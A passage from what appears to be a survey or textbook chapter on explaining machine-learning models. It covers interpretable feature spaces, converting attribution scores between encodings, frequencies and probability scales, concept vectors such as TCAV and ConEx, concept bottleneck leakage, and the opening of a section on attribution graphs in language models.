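Readers have to test what a highlighted region means because a pixel has no meaning of its own, but many other inputs are meaningful by themselves. Cinà and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a patient's risk from health records, with an explanation that gives the highest score to systolic blood pressure, the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts. Clinicians know what that is, and they can learn something from a reading of 180 even if they know nothing else about the patient. Because a clinician knows what the score refers to, she can dispute it. She might agree that the reading is worrying, or discount it because she knows it comes from a drug she prescribed.

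Cinà and colleagues therefore think that critics of attribution have wrongly extended a problem with images to tables. That seems right but incomplete, because the name of an input doesn't reveal how the model combined it with others. The model might respond to high blood pressure only in patients whose kidneys are also failing, and the score would still appear under "systolic blood pressure". Cinà and colleagues accept that tables have high-level features too, such as a type of patient that depends on glucose, body mass index and other measurements together. In f(x) = g(h(x)), a table gives the reader a familiar x but leaves h(x) hidden, as do other ways of making inputs familiar.

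### What makes an input familiar

Tables often contain inputs that nobody outside the development team could read. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, describe a model that helped social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. It was a simple linear model with more than 400 inputs, which people had chosen by hand and described in plain English. Even so, most of the social workers' confusion came from the inputs, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". "Interpretable" is evidently too vague a word for what they needed, and only 30 of the 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed gave any definition of an interpretable feature. They propose several separate properties:

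- A readable feature contains no unfamiliar codes, so "x12" fails.
- A human-worded feature uses the phrasing its readers would use, such as "the child has no siblings".
- An understandable feature refers to something in the real world that people can reason about. Age usually qualifies, but the logarithm of humidity may not.
- A meaningful feature is one that readers have reason to connect with the outcome.
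- An abstract concept combines several measurements into one idea, such as a student's "participation" in an online course.
- A trackable feature leads back to the raw data behind it.
- A simulatable feature comes with enough information for readers to recompute it. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could be a slope or a difference from the average.

Better wording can fix only some of these confusions. One expert understood the input "two parents have missing date of birth" but couldn't imagine why it would lower a child's risk. Confusion like this may be useful, because the model may have learned a quirk in how the records were kept.

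The interpretable feature space is the form of the data that is most natural for the explainee. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, present software that computes an explanation in whatever form the model needs and then converts it into this one. They distinguish four forms, which for the location of a block of houses might be:

| Feature space | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
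| Original | Storing the data as they arrive | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | Making predictions | "Neighbourhood is Oceanview" = true |
| Algorithm-ready | Running the explanation method | Neighbourhood = Oceanview |
| Interpretable | Informing the reader | Oceanview (San Francisco) |

The model-ready version uses one-hot encoding, which gives every neighbourhood its own yes/no column. The explanation method may need a single neighbourhood column, because shuffling the yes/no columns separately could create houses in two neighbourhoods or in none.

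### Did people find the converted explanations useful?

Zytek and colleagues asked 94 people to rate charts of SHAP scores from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The charts explained predictions of California house prices and students' results. Each person saw interpretable charts for one dataset and model-ready charts for the other.

| Participants | Interpretable | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|
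| Little experience with data (28) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More experience with data (36) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Worked in property (30, house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The conversion helped the people it was meant for, but those with more data experience rated the model-ready charts higher. In a second study, 20 new people saw both versions side by side. Those with little data experience preferred the interpretable chart in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the others preferred it in 61 of 80, so even people used to data seem to prefer it when they can compare the two.

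The written comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant asked about a model-ready chart, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Participants questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments on interpretable charts, such as by saying that income had too much influence on price, but in only one comment on model-ready charts. Cinà and colleagues hope clinicians will question models in this way. But participants didn't have to predict what the model would do, so the study doesn't show that they understood it. Familiar words could also mislead. Each row of the data described a whole block of houses, but one participant who worked in property took it for a single house and couldn't see how it could have 190 bedrooms.

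### Converting scores from one set of inputs to another

Suppose three one-hot columns for neighbourhoods have scores of +3, −1 and −0.5. Pyreal adds them up and reports +1.5 for "neighbourhood". The total stays the same, and if the model adds up the effects of its inputs, +1.5 is also the correct score for the neighbourhood as a whole.

For other models, the sum of the columns' Shapley values can be wrong. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding them up a "common misconception". For example, suppose a model adds $12,000 to the price of a house if it is in Oceanview and has a garden. The baseline is a house in Hilltop without a garden. The model checks that the Hilltop column says no, that the Oceanview column says yes, and that there is a garden. The price rises only when all three have changed, so each gets a third of the credit:

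neighbourhood: $4,000 + $4,000 = $8,000
garden: $4,000

But the neighbourhood is a single fact, so its two columns can change together. Then there are only two changes, and the neighbourhood and the garden get $6,000 each. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that grouping the columns this way gives the category the same score it would have had without the encoding. In their numerical example, adding the columns' separate scores often gave a total with the wrong sign.

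Undoing standardisation is easier. Standardisation subtracts the average from an input and divides by its standard deviation. If the average blood pressure is 130 and the standard deviation is 20, a reading of 180 becomes 2.5. A linear model with a weight of 0.4 gives it a score of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 relative to the average patient. In the original units, the weight is 0.02 and the score is still 0.02 × (180 − 130) = 1.0, so only the label on the chart has to change. Amoukou and colleagues prove that Shapley values stay the same under any smooth, reversible transformation of a single input. Gradient times input scores do change, because their implied baseline is zero. The score is 1.0 in standardised units but 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 in the original ones, where zero means no blood pressure.

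Integrated gradients can also change if the conversion is nonlinear. Take f = x₁x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, which gives each a score of ½. Now suppose the model receives u, the square root of x₂, so that f = x₁u². The start, the end and the predictions are the same as before, but the scores become

x₁: ∫₀¹ α² dα = ⅓
u: ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = ⅔

A straight line in u is not a straight line in x₂, so whoever computes the scores must choose the scale on which the input changes. Shapley values don't require this choice because they depend only on the start and end values.

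Some models use a weighted sum of several measurements as one input. The natural way to convert that input's attribution score is to divide it among the measurements in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. For instance, a spam filter might use c = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is the number of exclamation marks and x₂ the number of times "money" appears. An e-mail with four exclamation marks and three mentions of money has c = 2 + 6 = 8. If c's attribution score is 4, the exclamation marks get 1 and the mentions of money get 3.

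This division is exact for integrated gradients, since c moves in a straight line whenever x₁ and x₂ do, but it may not be exact for Shapley values. If the filter outputs 1 whenever c is at least 5, the mentions of money are enough on their own and the exclamation marks never matter. The Shapley values for the original inputs are then 1 and 0, while the proportional method gives ¾ and ¼. The results can also look alarmingly large when parts of the sum cancel out. If the parts are +10 and −9 and their sum, 1, has an attribution of 2, the two measurements get +20 and −18.

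Other conversions have no natural inverse. If an input is the highest of several readings, for example, it isn't obvious how the other readings should share its score. When Pyreal can't perform a conversion, it either skips it or stops converting at that point. Zytek and colleagues leave it to future work to formally check whether converted explanations remain faithful.

### Grouping pixels

Images have no columns to add up, so someone has to decide which pixels belong together. LIME, the method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), scores whole regions of an image:

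1. An algorithm divides the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. A list of ones and zeros records which regions are present. The original image is all ones.
3. LIME hides different combinations of regions and runs the model on each altered image.
4. It fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to images that are closer to the original. The weights of this linear model are the regions' scores.

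A separate algorithm, Quick-Shift by default, draws the regions, and other algorithms could draw them differently (*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, 2019), which can change what the reader sees. For example, if one half of a region adds 5 to the output and the other half subtracts 4, the whole region scores +1 and looks unimportant. The linear model also only approximates the model it explains.

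Weld and Bansal observed that such regions have no particular tie to the model's internal features. *Why Should I Trust You?* requires only that people can understand the units of an explanation, "regardless of the actual features used by the model".

### From time points to frequencies

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, observe that the gap between seeing an attribution and understanding it can be much larger for a time-series signal than for a photograph. A digital sound recording is a list of thousands of values per second, and no single value sounds like anything. People are much more familiar with pitch, which corresponds to frequency.

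Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, describe a way of moving scores from time points to frequencies without retraining the model. Let T be the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and let T⁻¹ be its inverse. Then

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

because transforming a signal and then transforming it back changes nothing. But the model can now be treated as one that takes frequencies T(x) as its input, and an attribution method can score those.

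A signal with two time points is enough to show how this works. Let x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. One can describe the same signal by its average, s = 3, and its swing around the average, d = 2, since x₁ = s + d and x₂ = s − d. If the model computes f = x₁ − x₂ = 4, gradient times input gives

time points: x₁ = 5, x₂ = −1
average and swing: s = 0, d = 4

Each pair adds up to 4. The second pair makes it obvious that the model's output depends only on the change, not on the average level.

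In real recordings, scores on time points and scores on frequencies can look very different. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of "zero". The network learned to rely on the noise and labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero" whatever the digit was. The scores on time points gave only a faint clue, which was that the silent parts at the beginning and end seemed to matter. The scores on frequencies were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. For another network, which classified heartbeats with 95.3% accuracy, the highest score went to the average level of the signal in 44.3% of cases, rather than to the peaks and intervals that cardiologists look at.

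The Fourier transform loses no information, and Vielhaben and colleagues' scores keep the same total after it. But it doesn't show when a frequency occurred, so analysts often divide a signal into short windows and transform each one separately. Shorter windows show timing more precisely but blur the frequencies. In a test with known frequencies, 94% of the positive score fell on the correct frequencies when the researchers transformed the whole signal, compared with 36% when each window covered a tenth of it. Long windows had no disadvantage in that test because the signals were steady, but in speech they would blur the order of the sounds.

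Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to any differentiable, reversible transform. In one example, a network estimates heart rate from a wristband. When its estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the highest scores were on the heartbeat's frequency and twice that frequency. When it was off by about 27 beats per minute, the highest scores were on frequencies unrelated to the heart. For brain recordings, the researchers used a transform that separates the signal into independent sources, such as a seizure and muscle movement. For a forecasting model, they used one that separates the long-term trend from seasonal changes.

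The analyst has to choose the transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce maps that look clean but are misleading. Faithfulness tests alone can't settle the choice. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on several transforms and found that none was best on every measure. When the researchers restored only the parts of the signal that one method had ranked highest, the network gave the correct sleep stage an average probability of 0.95, although it was right only 80% of the time on complete signals. The method may have picked out whatever favoured the correct answer, rather than describing what the network normally does.

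### Log-odds and probabilities

Outputs need translating too, because many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the total into a probability p only at the end. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −2 for some disease, and two inputs contribute +1.0 and +1.5.

| Contributions included | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| First only | −1.0 | 26.9% |
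| Second only | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Both | +0.5 | 62.2% |

A patient would probably like to know how many percentage points the first input added to the probability. It adds 15.0 points if it is added before the second input (from 11.9% to 26.9%) and 24.5 if it is added after (from 37.8% to 62.2%). Shapley values average the results from the two orders, giving 19.7 points to the first input and 30.6 to the second. Dividing the total of 50.3 points in proportion to the log-odds contributions gives 20.1 and 30.2. Both methods are reasonable conventions, but the model doesn't determine which one to use.

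*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) makes the same point for models that are linear in log-odds. An input's score in log-odds depends only on that input's own value, but its score in probability also depends on the other inputs' values. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) charts the same model on both scales and shows that even the ranking of inputs can change between them.

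Probabilities can also hide evidence when a model is already confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs that largely repeat each other. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large drop, but lower the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. A reader who saw only the probabilities could conclude that the sign hardly mattered.

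The choice between log-odds and probability also matters when a method averages over missing inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds could be 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88.1%. But the two probabilities are 50% and 98.2%, and their average is 74.1%. An explanation that starts from 88.1% will give different scores from one that starts from 74.1%.

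Odds are a partial solution. A contribution of +1.0 multiplies the odds by e¹ ≈ 2.7, and one of +1.5 multiplies them by about 4.5, whichever is applied first. This conversion is exact, but many people find odds harder to think about than percentages. For them, an explanation could give the starting and final probabilities, along with the order used for the steps in between.

### When the output has no name

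Some models turn each input into a vector rather than a single value such as a probability or a price. Other programs then use this list of numbers for tasks such as searching or grouping. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that ordinary attribution methods need a single output to explain, but nobody knows what an individual number in such a vector means.

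Their first solution is to explain the whole vector at once. For an input x, they define a new function

g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂). At x = (1, 2) the vector is (3, 2), so

g(x′) = 3(x′₁ + x′₂) + 2x′₂ = 3x′₁ + 5x′₂

With a baseline of zero, the inputs score 3 × 1 = 3 and 5 × 2 = 10. The total is 13, the squared length of the vector (3² + 2²). These scores show which inputs shaped the vector, but not what it represents.

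Their other solution uses examples the reader already knows. If a network turns an unfamiliar handwritten digit into the vector (2, 1), a clear 7 from the training data into (2.1, 0.9) and a clear 4 into (−1, 3), it is treating the new digit much more like the 7. An explanation can show the closest training examples, perhaps weighted by closeness. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested methods that do this on handwritten digits, heartbeats and small photographs. The examples the methods ranked highest shared the new input's true label much more often than those they ranked lowest, even though the networks were trained without labels.

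The examples depend heavily on the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained networks on the same digits for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts, and the correlations between the networks' example scores were only 0.06 to 0.12. Low correlations are expected if the networks organise digits differently, though noise in the method could also lower them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined networks whose training encourages each number in the vector to track one property, such as a shape's position or size. Heat maps for the individual numbers were still hard to interpret. A shape's edges show both its position and its size, so the heat maps for two numbers with different meanings can highlight the same pixels.

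Similar examples avoid this problem because the reader sees whole inputs, but he or she still has to work out what the examples have in common. If a network matches a dog on a sofa with three other dogs on sofas, it may be responding to the dogs, the sofas or both. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues found that showing people three similar images helped them judge a classifier's labels for everyday objects but made them worse at judging its labels for dog breeds.

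## Can human concepts describe what a model has detected?

A reader can start from a familiar concept, such as "striped", and look for it inside the model, instead of looking for what a set of examples has in common. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method for this, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors).

### A direction for "striped"

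The activations of one layer of a network are a list of numbers, so each image is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A concept vector is a direction in that space. To find the one for "striped", an analyst takes four steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
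3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, and scale it to length 1.

The network doesn't need to have been trained with a label for "striped", and the examples can come from outside its training data. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than other concepts did.

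A network can represent stripes without using them, so TCAV then measures whether a small step in the concept's direction would raise the score for a label. In f(x) = g(h(x)), with h ending at the chosen layer and v as the concept vector,

sensitivity = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score for this image.

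The TCAV score is the share of a label's images with a positive sensitivity to the concept. If 70 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.7. The score ignores the size of the sensitivities, so it would still be 0.7 if all 70 were only 0.004. It therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 70% of the decision.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and use a t-test to check that the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a standard network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the t-test. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes another check, which compares a concept's scores with those of random concepts, whose "examples" are random pictures.

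### Objects and captions

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The networks differed in how often the captions were wrong during training. The researchers then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on them. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but they varied in how much they relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched both results.

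Fifty people saw heat maps for two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is a bad result for heat maps, because the object and the caption were in different places, so location alone should have been enough to tell them apart. Yeh and colleagues say that people who saw TCAV scores almost always chose correctly, although the original paper describes no such test.

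TCAV can also show where a model differs from an expert. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. Because the explanation named this sign, the doctor they consulted could object to it, and she said she would like to tell the model to give it less weight.

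### Whiskers and blades of grass

Even when an explanation names a concept, the reader may be wrong about what activated it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a cat as a carnivore, with an explanation that attributes the decision to the concept "whiskers". The cat has whiskers, so a reader will naturally assume that they activated the concept. But long blades of grass in the background may have activated it instead. The model would then also label an animal without whiskers as a carnivore if it stood in similar grass, which would surprise the reader.

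A concept score therefore has the opposite gap to an attribution: it describes the representation but not its cause in the input.

Concept scores often omit the contrast case too. "Striped fur" could mean striped rather than plain, or striped rather than dotted. Kim and colleagues partly address this with relative concept vectors, which they fit by separating striped examples from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random photographs. These vectors make the contrast explicit but don't show what in the picture activated the concept.

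### Putting concepts on the map

*ConEx*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines concept vectors with heat maps. It finds its concepts automatically. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for a golden retriever. Another program, GroundedSAM, then tries to outline each attribute in photographs of the class. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the photographs and passes a test of how much of the object the outlines cover. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

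ConEx then computes the concept vector by averaging the activations of 100 outlined pieces that show the concept and subtracting the average of 100 pieces that show other concepts. If pieces with a yellow beak average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). Using pieces instead of whole photographs keeps much of the background out of the vector. The average similarity between the vectors and new examples of their concepts was 0.68 with pieces and 0.59 with whole photographs.

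To locate the beak in a new image, ConEx multiplies the activations at each position by this vector, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the result for a typical beak. In the example, a typical beak gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A position with activations (2, 1) gives 3, so it scores 0.6. A position with activations (1, 3) gives −1, so it scores 0.

This map shows where the network detects the concept, but not whether the detection matters. ConEx therefore multiplies it by an attribution map, so that a position scores highly only if the concept is active there and the position also contributed to the output. Finally, it blacks out the concept's region and measures the relative fall in the label's probability:

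weight = (p − p without the region) / p

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is 0.75. The final heat map is the sum of all the concept maps, each multiplied by its weight.

ConEx did better than eight attribution methods, though often narrowly, on standard tests that reveal or delete the highest-scoring pixels and track the model's confidence. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 59.1 on the test that reveals pixels, and the next best method scored 58.0. ConEx also led on a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. But the importance its explanations gave to a part had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the effect of removing that part (a correctness score of 0.64, where 0.5 means no relationship).

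The 58 people in its user study saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts for the same class. They could pick up to three, or none.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 |

(ACE and MCD are earlier methods that extract concepts from a network automatically.)

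So people found it easier to tell what ConEx's concepts referred to, though they did not have to predict the classifier's answers.

ConEx partly answers the whiskers objection, because a reader could see the mistake if the map for "whiskers" highlighted the grass. But a map over the cat's muzzle would not show whether the vector responds to whiskers or to fur of a certain colour. Blacking out a region also removes everything in it, so something other than the named concept may have caused the fall in probability. The list of concepts comes from GPT-4o's description of the class, before anyone examines the classifier, so a feature that GPT-4o would not mention cannot appear in the explanation.

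The maps also don't work for vision transformers. ConEx can still build concept vectors for them by averaging the activations of the patches that overlap an outlined piece, and can use these vectors to estimate how much a concept matters to a class overall. But because patches exchange information, the activations at one position may describe something elsewhere in the image. A small feature such as a beak may also be split between patches. ConEx therefore can't show where in an image a transformer detects a concept, and the whiskers objection applies in full.

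### Models that have to use named concepts

All these methods look for human concepts in a network that was free to learn others. A concept bottleneck model must base its prediction on human concepts. Its first part, h, gives each named concept a score, such as 0.9 for "black wings", and its second part, g, predicts the label from those scores. The full model is f(x) = g(h(x)), and the designer chooses which concept each score in h(x) represents. Training requires images labeled with the concepts as well as the final answer.

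*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes how a user can correct a concept score and have the model predict again. For example, a radiologist could tell a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be very hard to express by editing pixels.

But the scores can contain more information than the concepts they are named after. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings. The true answer to "does it have black wings?" is yes for both, so it can't be used to distinguish them. But if the model gives one species a score of 0.91 and the other 0.99, the second part can tell them apart perfectly. A reader would see "black wings" in both cases and not know how the model had chosen between them.

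Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for it, where c is a concept's true value, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the label:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. In the example, c gives 0 bits about the species, ĉ gives 1 bit, and H(y) is 1 bit, so the leakage is 1. A similar formula measures how much more information the scores give about each other than the true concepts do.

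A model can have low leakage without using its concepts to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found leakage of 0.052 for a basic concept bottleneck model, up to 0.108 for two others, and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth design predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't require extra information to be hidden in them.

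### Which part of the bird?

The usual test for concept bottleneck models is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as wing colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first trained classifiers to identify the species using only the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models exceed 70%.

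Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that the 37.5% is not a strict limit. Only one person annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a yes/no label leaves out the degrees of a colour or shape that an image can show. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

Much of the extra species information in the concept scores seems to come from the model's access to the whole bird. When the researchers restricted a ResNet-50 to small patches, so that each concept score depended on a single patch, a second program's accuracy at identifying the species from those scores fell from 72% to 43%, which is close to the accuracy that the human annotations support.

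Even then, the scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. Models usually train on labels that are the same for every photograph of a species, so a photograph of a bird's head still has the label for its tail. The easiest way to predict the tail label correctly is to recognise the species from the head. Saralajew and colleagues found that their patch-based model used the head to predict the labels for the body, wings and tail. A model could get every concept right this way, by identifying the species and giving the attributes that go with it.

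They also covered up body parts in images given to a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Its concept scores barely changed when the relevant part was hidden. In an earlier test that they cite, a concept's score in another kind of concept model stayed at 87% to 90% of its original value after researchers deleted the region it was supposed to describe. The whiskers objection therefore applies to real models, where the score for one body part can depend on another, such as the bird's head.

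It also affects interventions. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, then the second part of the model has learned to use it as evidence about the species. A user who inspects the beak and corrects the score may therefore change the prediction for reasons that have little to do with beaks.

### Is leakage always bad?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", a model that can use only the listed concepts will do badly at identifying reptiles. He trained models on CUB with just 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unnamed features reached 73.3%. Both models predicted the concepts themselves about equally well.

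To keep such a model correctable, he proposes training it to predict well when someone sets all the concepts to their true values. The leaky model trained this way also gave its largest weights to mostly the same concepts as the other model. On average, the two shared 4.3 of their top five concepts for each species. This is reassuring, but a large weight on "curved beak" is not evidence that the score comes from the beak. The 500 unnamed features also remain unexplained. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is only partial, but points out that the alternative is an equally partial explanation of a less accurate model.

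People will rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can make a prediction worse. Suppose that a model needs a total of 1 to give the right answer. The named concept should contribute 1, but the model has wrongly scored it 0 and has learned to make up the difference with an unnamed feature. If a user accurately corrects the named concept, the total becomes 2 and the prediction is now worse. The same can happen when errors in two named concepts cancel out and a user corrects only one of them.

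Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large however close a model comes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage. The extra features must contain whatever the concepts miss, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's score. Espinosa Zarlenga had already warned that these conditions guarantee nothing unless the second part of the model is suitable. In Verghese and colleagues' experiments, his training method reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting a few. They added a penalty for any rise in error as corrections accumulate, and using both methods made harmful corrections much rarer and much less damaging.

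### Explaining a plan in the user's own words

An explanation can also use concepts that the user supplies. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) does this for systems that plan a series of actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the system plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left. The system's explanation is that "move left" requires there to be no skull on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull instead, the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, whereas the system's whole plan costs 20.

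The user provides the vocabulary, and a separate classifier learns to recognise each concept from positive and negative examples. To explain why an action failed, the system lists the concepts that were absent when it failed, such as "holding the key", "on a ladder" and "no skull on the left". It then tries the action in other nearby situations. If moving left works without the key and away from the ladder, the system rules out both concepts, which leaves the skull on the left as the explanation.

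If the user had never mentioned skulls, the list would have become empty, and the system would have reported that the vocabulary was insufficient. The user might then have found the missing concept with the help of automatically written descriptions of features, or learned a new one. Few other methods warn users that their vocabulary is insufficient. TCAV, for example, scores whatever concepts it receives, and its scores don't show when the important one is missing.

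The warning can fail. If the user omits skulls but includes "on the upper platform", and the action happens to work only on the upper platform in the situations the system tries, the system keeps that concept and gives the user a plausible but wrong explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues reduce this risk by attaching a probability to each explanation, which also accounts for mistakes by the concept classifiers. The system found the right explanation in all their tests. Its lowest probability was 0.51, for a concept present in so many situations that its presence was weak evidence.

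In a user study, students played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. When they made an illegal move, one group was told which condition they had failed to meet, and the other saw a heat map that highlighted the switch along with other areas. The first group finished in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. Both groups could see the switch, so naming the condition helped. But the students were learning a rule of the game, which is easier to put into words than most of what an image classifier computes.

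### When concepts are correlated or missing

Concept vectors pick up whatever their examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the examples included suits and ties.

A TCAV score can therefore be high for a concept that the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer has one number for stripes and another for grass, and most of the striped examples are zebras on grass. The vector for "striped" might be (0.8, 0.6). If the model recognises zebras only by the grass, its gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity to "striped" is 0.6 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible. Repeating the procedure with other random photographs won't reveal the problem, because the grass is in the striped examples every time.

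Comparing striped things on grass with plain things on grass should give a vector close to (1, 0) and a sensitivity close to zero. This would expose the mistake, but the analyst would have to think of grass to make the comparison.

Another check is to erase a concept from the activations and see whether the answer changes. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, point out that a sensitivity score doesn't establish whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for an answer. They search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all other listed concepts are erased, or that change the answer when the sets themselves are erased. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" from the list was enough to preserve the answer "ship". Sets matter because a model may use one concept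 when another is erased, in which case erasing either one alone doesn't change the answer.

Correlation between concepts is a problem here too, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter others in practice. Suppose "striped" is the direction (1, 0), "grass" is the direction (0.6, 0.8), and an image has activations (5, 5). Its strength along "grass" is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Erasing the stripes leaves (0, 5), which reduces the strength along "grass" to 4. If the model's answer then changes, the drop in grass may be the reason.

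Missing concepts call for a different measure. Yeh and colleagues define completeness as the share of a model's accuracy, above random guessing, that one can recover from the concept scores alone:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − guessing) / (accuracy of model − guessing)

If guessing gives 50%, the model reaches 90% and the concepts give 70%, completeness is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.5. Yeh and colleagues also describe a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its yes/no inputs are present, with each input present half the time. Completeness is 1 if the concepts cover every input, but falls to 0 if they leave out one, because the output is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other inputs are.

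High completeness doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a model's activations separate the classes, scores along random directions will very probably separate them too, given enough directions relative to the number of activations. Someone could label those random directions "curved beak" and "red wing" and get an accurate model with a full list of meaningless concept names.

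## How are the internal features of language models described in words?

With concept vectors and bottleneck models, researchers start from a name, such as "striped", and connect it to a model's activations. Researchers who study language models more often start by finding the internal features that produced an answer, then look for words to describe them.

### From Dallas to Austin

The usual example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Attribution scores would probably be high for the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas". They would not show whether the model first derived "Texas" from "Dallas" or had learned to output "Austin" when "capital" and "Dallas" occur together.

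An attribution graph can show the difference. It is a diagram of which inputs and internal features influenced one another, and by how much, in producing an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They found that, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first retrieves the state and then its capital. The route runs from "Dallas" through a Texas feature to "Austin". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a very similar route in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

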